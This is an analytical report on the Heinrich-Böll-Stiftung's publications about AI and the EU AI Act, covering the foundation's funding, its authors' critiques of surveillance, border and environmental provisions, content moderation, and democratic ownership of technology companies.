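# The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's publications on AI governance and the EU AI Act

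## What is the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, and what does it publish on AI?

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung is a German political foundation based in Berlin with close ties to the Green party, Alliance 90/The Greens. It is named after the novelist Heinrich Böll and took its present form in 1997, when three predecessors merged. Germany has seven such foundations at federal level, each close to one party. They run civic education, award scholarships, support partner organisations abroad and publish on policy, and the state pays for nearly all of it. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung has published on artificial intelligence since at least 2018, and on the EU's AI Act since the week after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021.

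### Party, law and money

Despite the word *Stiftung* (foundation) in its name, the organisation is a registered association, with a general assembly and a supervisory board. It relies on grants rather than the endowment that supports a foundation in the strict legal sense. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Annual Report* (2025) puts revenue for 2024 at €97.9 million, on preliminary figures, up 0.8% from the year before. About 66% was public project funding, 34% was general funding, and 0.25% came from third parties. The largest funder was the Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development, which gave €36.8 million for work abroad. Because the foundation depends on grants, it abandoned its plans for a new building in Berlin when Germany's coalition government collapsed in the autumn of 2024 and future budgets became uncertain.

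The foundation spent €88.6 million, 42% of it on international activities and 14% on scholarships. It spent €1.75 million, excluding salaries, on events, publications and dossiers in Germany across all subjects, so the head office's work on AI is modest in scale.

In 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted state grants to party-affiliated foundations on the condition that they work independently of the parties. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung so chooses its own executives and sets its own priorities, and its imprint prohibits using its publications for election campaigning. In the summary of its 2023 annual report, it calls itself independent of the party and its parliamentary group but "an integral part of the green movement". Its publications on AI are therefore likely to reflect Green politics, but this doesn't mean that the party ordered or approved any particular article.

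### Which offices publish, and in what form

The foundation has 38 international offices at 35 locations, but only a few write regularly about AI. The Brussels office supplies much of the material on EU law. The foundation's *Accessibility* page describes it as a "dialogue office", which represents the foundation to European institutions, associations and media. APRU, an association of Pacific Rim universities, ran a webinar series on regulating AI with the foundation. APRU's *The Heinrich Böll Stiftung (hbs)* lists Brussels, Washington, Hong Kong and the Berlin head office as the places where the foundation works on AI. Also in Berlin, the Gunda Werner Institute, which works on feminism and gender democracy, and Heimatkunde, a portal on migration and diversity, have their own AI pages. Other offices contribute occasionally, such as Tel Aviv, which has a backgrounder by Christian Djeffal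 on how the EU regulates AI.

Most of the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's output on AI is short. Its Brussels AI list has 20 items from February 2022 to November 2025: eleven commentaries, four analyses, two interviews, two pieces in a series called "3 Questions", and one essay. The foundation publishes longer work as reports, e-papers and policy papers, and it also produces podcasts, event recordings and newsletters.

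These lists are incomplete, so any count based on them covers only part of the output. The Brussels office's article lists have about 20 entries each, while the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Technology and Digitalisation* page has 102 more articles and 18 more publications on that wider subject. The head office's German page, *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)*, has 28 more articles on AI.

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung often publishes dossiers, which collect several texts on one theme, but few appear to deal with AI. None of the ten latest dossiers from its Brussels office is about AI; they cover topics such as heat pumps, the EU budget and Chernobyl. The foundation's German-language digital policy list includes a dossier on strategies against disinformation and digital propaganda, an analysis of the Digital Services Act by Charlotte Freihse and Clara Ruthardt, and an analysis by Georg Materna of how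 young people get their news. It also includes several of the Brussels office's commentaries on AI, which are in English with German summaries.

The head office's own German-language publications are mostly about AI and the climate, and they are more hopeful than the Brussels commentaries. Franziska Busse, who handles digital policy there, writes in a booklet from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung (2024) that it should help readers better understand what AI can do against the climate crisis. A practitioners' session that Busse moderated in July 2025 addressed AI's own energy use. According to the notes, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Praxis Session KI-Anwendungen* (2025), the experts discussed the rebound effect, in which people use a technology more as it becomes more efficient, so total energy consumption can end up higher than before. They presented eight guidelines for companies, including calculating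 a model's energy use and carbon footprint, but conceded that the guidelines were only recommendations and that nobody had yet found a way to guarantee compliance.

### The output from 2021 to 2026

On 29 April 2021 the Washington office published the foundation's first item on the AI Act, an interview by Angela Chen with Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. According to the teaser on the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Digitalization* page, Chander objected that the draft centred the needs of businesses over those of people. The foundation's earlier publications on AI include a 2018 report on autonomous weapons, which called for clear rules on military AI and a worldwide ban on such weapons, and an October 2019 essay on AI hype by Nakeema Stefflbauer, the oldest item on the Gunda Werner Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

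In June 2021, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's head office published an e-paper on AI and climate change, and its Brussels office published two on content moderation, the sorting and removal of posts by platforms. The Brussels papers examined how moderation treats LGBTIQA+ people and Black women, and came out in time for the negotiations on the Digital Services Act. In 2022, José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira and Thiago Guimarães Moraes compared European and Brazilian bills on AI, with attention to labour and the environment. That October, the Brussels office published a set of policy papers by Jim Killock on British and EU digital regulation, one of which covers the proposed AI Act and the technical standards meant to support it.

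The first piece about chatbots on the list is Jeffrey Chan's commentary on the ethics of talking to them, published in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. Aifric Campbell's essay on love in the age of AI appeared the same month. Katharina Klappheck wrote about the low-paid women who label data and assemble hardware, and Drew Mitnick wrote about President Biden's executive order on AI.

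Output grew in 2024, the year the EU adopted the Act. Eight of the 20 items in the Brussels AI list date from that year, compared with four each from 2022, 2023 and 2025. The year began with a conference in Berlin on whether AI was growing bigger instead of greener, and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published a German report on it by Jaana Müller-Brehm and Merlin Münch. In April, Laranjeira de Pereira wrote another piece, a commentary on the Act and the environment. In October, Lena Rohrbach wrote for the Gunda Werner Institute about what the Act means for people who flee.

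From the end of 2024, the publications take a more geopolitical tone. That December, a month before Donald Trump returned to office, Frederike Kaltheuner examined the EU's turn to industrial policy for AI. By September 2025, Mitnick and Teresa Eder were calling for a "firewall" against American technology coercion. In February 2026, Sophie al Mutawaly analysed AI deregulation in the United States and the EU. In April, the Brussels office hosted a conversation between Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, and Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament. On 30 June, the office published *Democratic by design*, a report on who owns the technology companies. Two later pieces return to older concerns. Roshan Melwani's essay of 15 July, on Heimatkunde's *Artificial Intelligence* page, covers AI in British decisions about refugee status, and an analysis published by the head office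 on 28 July covers image abuse against women and queer people in India.

The environment is the most persistent subject. Five of the 20 items in the Brussels AI list deal mainly with the material effects of AI, or of digitalisation more broadly, from water use to mining in the global South, and others touch on them. Discrimination comes up throughout the period, in publications from nearly every office. Labour is mostly discussed alongside the environment or discrimination, as in Klappheck's article. Work on borders and asylum comes mainly from the Gunda Werner Institute and Heimatkunde, and no item in the Brussels AI list is devoted to it. Corporate power was a background theme until late 2024 and has since become one of the main ones. These subjects fit the foundation's stated aims, which include defending individuals "against excessive state and economic power". Most of the foundation's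 authors treat AI as something that governments and companies impose on people.

By comparison, the foundation rarely publishes on loss of control over advanced AI, the worry that people might one day be unable to correct or stop a very capable system. The closest example is a February 2022 interview with Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Its title, "We need to be careful what we optimize our AI systems for", refers to a central problem in that centre's field, that a system pursuing a badly chosen goal can cause harm by achieving it. Nitzberg called for models that are safe for humans and can explain their decisions, and for standards and oversight. On the same day, the foundation's Brussels office published an interview with Jessica Newman, who led the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term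 Cybersecurity. Newman discussed the risks that arise when AI interacts with society and the idea of a bill of rights for an AI-enabled world, and thought talk of an AI divide between the United States and the EU was exaggerated.

Ekaterina Venkina, a journalist on one of the foundation's transatlantic fellowships, conducted both interviews for German media outlets, so they are weak evidence that the foundation itself is interested in loss of control. A conference report published the same month, on a European Leadership Network workshop about new technologies and nuclear decisions, covers a related danger, as does the 2018 report on weapons. No other title or summary in these lists addresses loss of control, although older articles outside the lists may.

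### Who speaks for the foundation

Signed articles often carry a notice that the views in them do not necessarily reflect those of the foundation. The foundation is responsible for choosing and publishing a text, and the author for its claims. For example, Laranjeira de Pereira argued that the AI Act was a missed opportunity for environmental protection. Publishing that argument does not mean the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung shares it.

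Texts by the foundation's leadership and staff come closer to an official position. In the annual report, staff write that the AI Act "lays an important foundation" for making technology companies take sustainability seriously, provided that authorities implement it effectively. This judgment is more favorable than the one in Laranjeira de Pereira's commentary. The Brussels office also uses "we" in its newsletters. In June 2026 its director, Roderick Kefferpütz, wrote in the newsletter that Europe's wish to catch up in AI was legitimate but that the larger question was what kind of society widespread use of AI would create. Kefferpütz also announced a "Knowledge Community on Tech & Democracy" with the Green European Foundation.

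The presidents' column carries more weight because the people who sign it run the organisation. Jan Philipp Albrecht and Imme Scholz take turns writing it each month, according to a note beneath the Warsaw office's copy of one column, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Trump and Big Tech*. Albrecht is a former Green member of the European Parliament and was its lead negotiator on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In *Trump and big tech*, Albrecht (2025) wrote that the American government under Trump was becoming an open opponent of digital regulation and that Europe's sovereignty was at stake. Still, a column is a president's contribution to a debate and doesn't bind the foundation's authors or the party.

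The foundation's choice of authors and guests also suggests where it stands. The serving politicians featured on digital matters in its Brussels lists are Greens: Geese several times, Rebecca Lenhard of the Bundestag, and Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, on spyware. The lists also include campaign groups such as European Digital Rights and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue. But the foundation makes room for other perspectives too. Payal Arora of Utrecht University challenged European pessimism about technology in a May 2024 "3 Questions" piece, and Kefferpütz's newsletter advertised an event on cybersecurity law held jointly with the German electrical and digital industry association.

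### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The law sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and backs its duties with fines. *The CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* points out that the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, by contrast, has no binding sanctions. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. High-risk systems, for instance in hiring, policing or border control, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Disclosure duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes, while most other AI systems face few duties or none. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, during the negotiations. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached agreement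 in December 2023 in a trilogue, the closed negotiation in which they settle the final wording of EU laws. Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most other rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

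## What do its authors criticise in the EU AI Act?

The foundation's most detailed objections to the AI Act are in an interview on surveillance, an article on refugees and a commentary on the environment. In the interview, Sarah Chander criticised a draft in April 2021, and lawmakers later met some of her demands. Lena Rohrbach and José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira wrote about the negotiated text in 2024. Most of the gaps these authors describe exist in the final law. However, Rohrbach wrongly claims that migration authorities need not register their AI systems, and is also wrong about when the national security exemption entered the negotiations.

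### Facial recognition and predictive policing

In Chen's interview, *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*, Chander granted that the draft banned live facial recognition in public places "in wording", but thought the exceptions were too broad. One allowed police to use it against terrorism, and racial justice groups had warned that European counter-terrorism measures over-profile Muslims. Another covered a list of serious crimes that included rape, murder and "swindling", a term she couldn't make sense of.

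The European Parliament and Council's final *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) keeps these exceptions in narrower form. Under Article 5(1)(h), police may identify people in real time in public places to find missing persons and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in listed offences. The draft used the European arrest warrant's list of 32 offences and required a maximum sentence of at least three years. Annex II of the final Act lists 16 offences, which do not include swindling, and the threshold is four years. Police must also complete an impact assessment and get permission from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they may start without permission and request it within 24 hours. Police can use these exceptions only if their country passes a law allowing it, so a member state can keep a complete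 ban.

In recital 33, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, lawmakers justify the exceptions by saying that the public interest in these cases outweighs the risks. This is easy to accept when a child has been abducted and hours matter, but harder to accept for environmental crime or organised robbery, which are also in Annex II and where delay often does less harm.

Chander's worry about terrorism still applies after the changes. A judge examines whether each search is necessary and proportionate, but even if every search passes that test, the searches as a whole could affect mainly Muslims. The annual reports that Article 5(6) requires might not reveal such a pattern, because they only have to include the number of decisions on police requests and their results.

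The ban is also limited to live identification. Police may run recorded footage through facial recognition, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a note to member states' ambassadors, explains that police can obtain authorisation for this before the search or within 48 hours, and may not search without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

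Chander raised the related problem of software that guesses a person's race, disability or gender identity. The draft did not ban all such systems or class them all as high-risk. Article 5(1)(g) now bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint, to infer race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, but it does not mention disability or gender identity.

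Chander wanted a ban on predictive policing software, which estimates who will offend or where crime will occur. She disagreed with the many people who, she said, believe that "de-biasing" these systems would stop them from directing police towards poor and racialised communities. The systems operate amid racial and class inequality, and in her view no technical tweak or better dataset could prevent discriminatory results.

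Article 5(1)(d) meets part of that demand. It bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. It also generally does not cover software that forecasts where crime will happen, because it concerns predictions about individuals. The Council called the ban "limited and targeted".

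For the high-risk systems that remain legal, Article 10 requires providers (the companies or bodies that develop them) to examine their training data for bias and correct it. For much of predictive policing, lawmakers thus chose the remedy that Chander had rejected. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) goes further by letting more companies and authorities process sensitive personal data to detect bias.

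In the interview, Chander did not compare police software with officers working without it, and whether she is right depends on that comparison. Officers without software also work in unequal societies, and if they discriminate as much as the software does, a ban would change little. Software might still be worse, since it can repeat one error across a police force and make a biased decision look neutral, but that has to be shown for particular systems. Chander referred to American experience only in general terms and said that she had not researched every high-risk use in detail.

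### Self-assessment and the rights of affected people

Chander also objected that developers would judge for themselves whether their high-risk systems met the requirements, and she wanted outside checks. She asked why lawmakers would call the systems high-risk at all if they trusted developers that much.

The final Act changed little on this point. Under Article 43, providers check their own systems for most of the listed uses, including policing, hiring and migration. But providers of biometric systems need an outside assessment unless they have fully applied harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to show how a company can comply.

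According to Recital 125, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while AI systems in areas such as hiring carry different kinds of risk. Outside audits also cost money, which burdens small companies most. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers later acknowledged that member states were late in setting up their assessment frameworks, which supports the concern about capacity. Requiring outside checks from the start would probably have run into a shortage of qualified auditors. That is a good reason to phase the checks in, but not to leave them out permanently.

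The Act now allows more self-assessment in one respect than the draft Chander criticised. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system for a listed use is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exception. The Digital Omnibus on AI keeps the registration requirement but reduces the information required.

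Chander's broadest complaint was that the draft regulated the relationship between companies that develop AI and organisations that use it, but left out the people affected. "What rights do I have", she asked, if a system wrongly profiles me? The draft added none, although European data protection law already gave people some rights, including rights concerning fully automated decisions, which the Act leaves intact.

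The final Act adds two rights. Under Article 85, anyone who believes that someone has broken the rules can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority must handle the complaint under its own procedures, but the complainant has no right to a particular outcome. The Council had included the right to complain in its negotiating position in December 2022, according to Pingen (2023), *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly harms them. The explanation must cover the decision's main elements and the system's role in it, though other laws may restrict this right.

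Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to carry out an assessment. In its note, the Council described the duty as a "light version" that is "relatively easy to comply with".

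Chander expected a fight over who decides what counts as high-risk, and wanted affected people to have a say. The Commission still proposes additions to the high-risk list under Article 7, though Parliament or the Council can block them. The Commission must consider documented reports of harm and imbalances of power between the user of a system and the people subject to it. Civil society groups have seats on an advisory forum but no vote on the list.

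### Refugees and borders

In the Gunda Werner Institute's *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, Rohrbach argues that the AI Act protects refugees less than people who do not have to flee, although a law that regulates AI more strictly as the risk rises should protect refugees especially well.

Rohrbach's first example is emotion recognition, software that infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as facial expressions. Greece, Latvia and Hungary have tested one such system, iBorderCtrl, at their borders. She cites a study in which emotion recognition software rated Black basketball players as more aggressive than white ones. She points out that the Act bans the technology at work and in education, but migration authorities may still use it.

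The ban on emotion recognition in Article 5(1)(f) covers only workplaces and schools. Shops and police forces also fall outside it, so this limit does not put refugees at a special disadvantage. The Act does not authorise border guards to use the technology either. It classifies such systems as high-risk, and according to recital 63, this classification does not make a use lawful under other legislation.

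Rohrbach's criticism of the reasoning behind the ban is stronger. In recital 44, the Parliament and Council cite "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, and justify the ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education. In recital 60, they describe migrants as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions. An asylum seeker has far less power over a border officer than most employees have over an employer, and the Parliament and Council give no reason in the recitals for treating the two cases differently.

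Rohrbach also objects that border checkpoints do not count as public places. Under Recital 19, publicly accessible spaces "should not include prisons or border control", although they do include airports and railway stations. The ban on live facial recognition by police therefore does not apply at the checkpoint itself.

Excluding borders from the ban affects systems that scan people against a database without their active involvement. These systems must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems and comply with data protection law, but they do not need the authorisation required elsewhere under Article 5. Travellers may expect officers to identify them at a border, but the exclusion is not needed for gates that compare a traveller's face with their passport photo, because this is verification, which the ban never covered.

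The problem is in some ways larger than Rohrbach describes. Article 5(1)(h) covers live identification only for law enforcement, meaning preventing and prosecuting crime and carrying out sentences. According to recital 38, it does not cover authorities that use live identification for other purposes, wherever they do so. An immigration authority looking for people without residence permits might therefore escape the ban even in an ordinary street, provided its purpose was not criminal enforcement.

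Rohrbach argues that border surveillance contributes to deaths because refugees who fear violence or illegal pushbacks take more dangerous routes to avoid detection. The study she quotes found a correlation between the locations of surveillance technology, migrant routes and human remains. This fits her explanation, but governments also install surveillance where many people already cross, so the correlation alone does not show that surveillance causes deaths.

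Rohrbach writes, incorrectly, that migration and security authorities are exempt from registering in the Act's EU database of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 49*, which shows the text in force since July 2026, requires registration for policing, migration, asylum and border control too, but in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Entries in this section omit the description of the data that a system uses and how it works, and the authority using the system does not have to file a summary of its impact assessment. Statewatch's *Annex II*, an annotated copy of the registration form, marks the fields that do not apply.

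Journalists and refugee organisations cannot open the register, so it is little more use to them than having none, and the practical consequence Rohrbach describes mostly stands. She gives the example of an algorithm that sorted British visa applications from 2015 to 2020. It relied partly on a list of "problematic" nationalities, and its own decisions fed back into the list, so applicants from some countries almost never received a visa. Britain withdrew the algorithm after campaign groups brought a complaint, which they could hardly have done without knowing it existed.

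Pingen reports that the Council wanted to protect sensitive operational data. That is reasonable for data on how police search for smugglers, but less so for data on software that sorts visa forms, and Article 49 treats both alike. Rohrbach overlooks a safeguard in Article 26(11), which obliges authorities to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. An asylum applicant should therefore learn that the authority used AI, even if the public cannot look the system up.

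Another exception, which Rohrbach does not mention, supports her case more directly. Article 14(5) requires at least two people to verify a match from a biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Rohrbach's last objection is that Article 2(3) excludes national security from the Act. She calls this a "blank check for abuse", because the Act does not define national security and each government can interpret the term for itself. She notes that Hungary invoked national security in 2018 to justify laws against civil society groups, and fears what far-right governments would do with the exemption.

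Rohrbach also writes that negotiators added the exemption only in the final stages, but Pingen reports that the Council had already excluded national security, defence and military purposes in its position of 6 December 2022, a year before the final trilogue. According to the Council's note on the compromise, negotiators only "fine tuned" the wording of the article and left the corresponding recital unchanged. The Commission's original draft had excluded only military systems, and Parliament accepted the wider exclusion in the trilogue, which may be what she had in mind.

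Lawmakers had limited room here because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone, and recital 24 relies on that division of powers. Under the same recital, the Act applies once an authority uses a security system for ordinary policing, even temporarily. But someone has to discover this use before the Act can be enforced, and a government that keeps a system secret on security grounds is unlikely to disclose it.

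### The environment

Laranjeira de Pereira's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection*, published by the foundation, traces the Act's environmental duties through the legislative process. The Commission proposed only voluntary measures. Parliament added binding ones in June 2023, in a position that passed by 499 votes to 28, but negotiators removed most of them in the trilogue. The table's last column uses the final Act's article numbers. Laranjeira de Pereira cites the provision on voluntary codes as Article 69, which is now Article 95.

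| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Trilogue and final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principle | None | Sustainable, environmentally friendly AI (Art. 4a(f)) | A non-binding principle in recital 27 |
| High-risk systems | No binding duty | Record energy use; measure resource use and environmental impact (Art. 12(2a)) | Commission requests standards on energy and other resources (Art. 40(2)) |
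| General-purpose AI models | No binding duty | Follow standards to reduce energy and resource use over the whole life cycle (Art. 28b(2)(d)) | Document known or estimated energy consumption (Art. 53(1)(a), Annex XI); standards on energy-efficient development (Art. 40(2)) |
| Impact assessment before use | None | Include foreseeable harm to the environment (Art. 29a(g)) | Fundamental rights only (Art. 27) |
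| Codes of conduct | Voluntary (Art. 69) | Voluntary (Art. 69) | Voluntary (Art. 95) |

According to the Council's note, environmental protection remains in the Act's statement of purpose, but later references to risk cover only health, safety and fundamental rights, "in line with the Council's mandate".

Laranjeira de Pereira doubts that standards can replace the deleted duties. Standards take a long time to write, and many of the people who write them work for companies that would have to pay for stricter ones. Article 40 mentions energy but leaves water, minerals and the rest under "other resources", so a lot depends on how precisely the Commission words its request for standards. Following a standard is also mostly voluntary, and companies need not publish their self-assessments.

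His prediction about time has held up. Warso and Shrishak (2024), in *Hope*, point out that the Commission sent its request to the standards bodies in May 2023, before the Act was final, and that the request did not cover energy consumption. The Commission therefore had to issue a new one. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, lawmakers cite late standards as a reason for amending the Act, though they mean standards for high-risk systems in general. Relying on standards is also legally weak here, because following a harmonised standard normally gives a company a presumption that it meets a binding requirement, and the Act contains no requirement to reduce energy use.

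Laranjeira de Pereira objects that the binding duty to document energy consumption covers only general-purpose AI models and excludes water, minerals, electronic waste and the resources that a model consumes after its release. The duty is even weaker than he suggests, because providers only have to give the documentation to the authorities on request and do not have to publish it, and Article 53(2) exempts most free and open-source models.

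In *Ally or adversary?*, a paper from the environmental research institute Öko-Institut, Peter Gailhofer regrets that the final Act has barely any binding environmental provisions. He notes that there is no uniform method for measuring consumption and no limit on it. The institute says the reporting duty also covers water, but Annex XI mentions only energy.

Warso and Shrishak note that providers of high-risk systems must also report serious harm to the environment as an incident, a duty that Laranjeira de Pereira leaves out. This duty applies when a system malfunctions or something else goes wrong, but not to the electricity and water it uses every day.

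The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy and water use. This supports one possible defence of the AI Act's narrow scope, that the Act regulates what AI systems do to people and energy law is the better place for rules on data centres. But the reported figures cover a whole data centre, which may run many models and other services, and the directive does not apply to data centres outside the EU.

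Many of the harms that concern Laranjeira de Pereira occur there. He describes a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, which would have used about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day in a region in severe drought. Residents had to go to court to get information about the project, and another ruling suspended construction. The foundation returned to the subject in 2025 with "AI wants our water".

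Laranjeira de Pereira expects little from the voluntary codes in Article 95, and compares them to the EU's code of practice on disinformation, which scholars have repeatedly criticised as ineffective. He would prefer laws that require developers and users of AI to disclose the resources they consume in training and in use, and that encourage environmental impact assessments. Parliament's version of the fundamental rights impact assessment would have covered foreseeable harm to the environment, but only for high-risk systems. Negotiators kept a lighter version of the assessment and dropped the environmental part. Many high-risk systems perform one specific task, and Warso and Shrishak note that general-purpose generative models need orders of magnitude more energy than these.

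## What do they say about the power of technology companies and the retreat from regulation?

The foundation's authors broadly agree that a few companies, most of them American, have too much power over online speech and digital infrastructure, and that the EU should enforce its laws against them. They disagree about whether public investment in large-scale AI would reduce or increase that power. The foundation published a critical analysis of the weakening of the AI Act while lawmakers were still negotiating the changes, but apparently nothing about the text they adopted.

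### Platforms and what they remove

In June 2021 the Brussels and Washington offices published two e-papers on content moderation. In *Algorithmic misogynoir in content moderation practice*, Marshall (2021) argues that platforms punish Black women for answering racist posts but leave the posts online. Misogynoir is hostility towards Black women that combines racism and sexism. Facebook, for example, took 15 minutes to delete a comment by Carolyn Wysinger, a Californian teacher, as hate speech. Wysinger was responding to the actor Liam Neeson's admission that he had once roamed the streets looking for a Black man to harm. Neeson's remarks stayed up. In April 2021 Twitter permanently banned Shana V. White, a computer science educator, over a sarcastic reply in an argument about Native Americans. It restored the account that evening and banned it again days later.

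Marshall concludes that platforms check replies more strictly than original posts. She proposes "backtracking", in which a platform that removes a reply also re-examines the post that provoked it.

A handful of cases cannot establish such a pattern. White's reply, as Marshall concedes, probably broke Twitter's rule on suicide and self-harm, so Twitter might have acted no matter who wrote it. Marshall also admits that outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem comes from algorithms and how much from users who report Black women's posts. Only the platforms have the figures to settle this, and she asks them to break down their moderation data by race and gender and to accept independent audits. Her legal proposals concern American law, above all Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. She makes no specific proposals for the Digital Services Act.

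Dinar (2021) reports in *The state of content moderation for the LGBTIQA+ community* that Google had removed the app of PlanetRomeo, a dating site for gay, bisexual and transgender people, from its store 11 times since 2013 for being "sexually sensitive". Instagram rejected advertisements from Salty, a newsletter for women, trans and nonbinary people, and labelled them as escort services. Salty later collected the experiences of 118 people, many of whom had lost posts or accounts. Their experiences show that wrongful removals happen, but not how common they are.

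Dinar wanted the law to give women's centres and queer support groups a formal link to the national authorities that enforce it. These groups would also become "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms prioritise, and would help users appeal against unjustified removals. Independent Social Media Councils of users, experts and affected communities would debate borderline cases in public. Platforms would have to do their moderation in the EU, under supervisors who speak the relevant language, and employ enough moderators for the amount of content users upload.

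Two of Dinar's aims are in tension. She wants platforms to stop removing lawful queer content, but also to act against "dangerous speech", which is legal but makes people more willing to accept hostility towards a group. She cites a study which found that Germany's 2018 social media law led platforms to remove too much. Rules against a category vaguer than illegal speech would probably make this worse. She recommends judging such posts case by case, which is slow and expensive, so her demand for more moderators matters more than it may seem.

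The final Digital Services Act meets some of these demands. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) explain in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* that large platforms must give clear and specific reasons whenever they remove or restrict content, and that a database collects these statements. This addresses the complaint of many Salty contributors that they never learned which rule they had broken. But the law creates no Social Media Councils, and its trusted flaggers report illegal content rather than defend users whose posts have disappeared. The database also does not record users' race or gender, so it cannot be used to test Marshall's claim. Such data would be even harder to get for Dinar's subject because, according to research she quotes, platforms often do not know a person's sexual orientation or gender identity.

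Dinar also noticed that the Commission's draft AI Act did not treat content moderation as high-risk, although it often relies on AI. The final Act does not list it as high-risk either.

Four years later, the Brussels office supported a factsheet written for the research group EU DisinfoLab, *Platforms' policies on climate change misinformation* (Romero-Vicente, 2025). It compares the rules of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. Only TikTok prohibits content that rejects the scientific consensus on climate change. YouTube stops people from earning advertising money from such content but does not remove it. X and LinkedIn have no climate policy, and Meta has withdrawn its Climate Science Center since 2023. None of the six has specific rules for climate disinformation made with AI.

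Romero-Vicente compared the platforms' published policies but did not monitor their content, so the comparison cannot show whether TikTok's users see less climate denial than YouTube's. The factsheet also notes doubts about how well TikTok enforces its rule.

The main recommendation is that the EU recognise climate disinformation as a "systemic risk" under the Digital Services Act, which would oblige the largest platforms to assess and reduce it. The factsheet is inconsistent about the current law. It says platforms have no legal duty to treat climate disinformation as a systemic risk, yet also faults them for omitting it from risk audits despite their obligations under Article 34(1)(c). That provision covers harm to civic discourse, elections and public security, and it is debatable whether climate denial falls under it. A formal designation would settle the question, but it would also pressure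 platforms to suppress false but legal statements, with the same danger of excessive removal that Dinar described in Germany.

### Who owns the companies

All three papers call for better rules and accept that private companies run the platforms. In *Democratic by Design*, Calabrese (2026) asks whether the companies themselves could be more democratic. Calabrese works for the European Partnership for Democracy, which published the report with the foundation. She drew on academic literature, about 30 interviews and two workshops.

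Calabrese sorts companies by ownership (public or private), purpose (profit or the common good) and control (concentrated or dispersed), which gives eight combinations. She compares six mainstream companies, including Meta, X and OpenAI, with six alternatives, including Mastodon, Signal and Wikimedia. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares with ten votes each, so they keep majority control with a minority of the capital. Wikimedia's community elects some of the board, and volunteers write and edit the content.

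Calabrese's central finding is that dispersed control matters more for participation than ownership or purpose do. A state-owned company can still leave decisions to a few people at the top, and a company can claim a public-interest mission without acting on it. The finding is plausible, but it follows largely from her definitions. She counts "participatory governance" among the mechanisms that disperse control, and she measures participation partly by how many people take part and how much influence they have, so companies with dispersed control are almost certain to do well on that measure.

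The cases also don't all fit the finding neatly. Calabrese's overview lists Signal under dispersed control, but she describes its governance as "relatively centralised" and says that users have no direct role. Signal offers privacy and open code, which people may value more than a vote. The report does not show that participation produces better products or decisions, although it cites research suggesting that foundation-owned firms can be more profitable and stable than conventional ones.

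Calabrese recommends five models, to be combined according to the sector:

| Model | Suited to | Control | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-private partnership | Cloud services, data centres, AI computing | Varies, but fairly concentrated | No built-in role for users or workers |
| Public broadcasting | Social media | Fairly dispersed, through independent boards | Less agile; needs large investment |
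| Cooperative | Content platforms, service marketplaces | Highly dispersed; members vote | Raises capital with difficulty; decides slowly |
| Purpose-driven company | Many sectors | Fairly concentrated, within legal limits | Profit may displace the mission |
| Decentralised non-profit | Open-source software, federated networks | Highly dispersed | Funding and coordination |

She cites OpenAI as an example of a purpose-driven company, but it is also her clearest example of investors putting pressure on a company's mission. For AI infrastructure she favours public-private partnerships, although they do poorly on the criterion she considers most important. Her preferred models are easiest to apply where computing is cheap, which is not the case for advanced AI.

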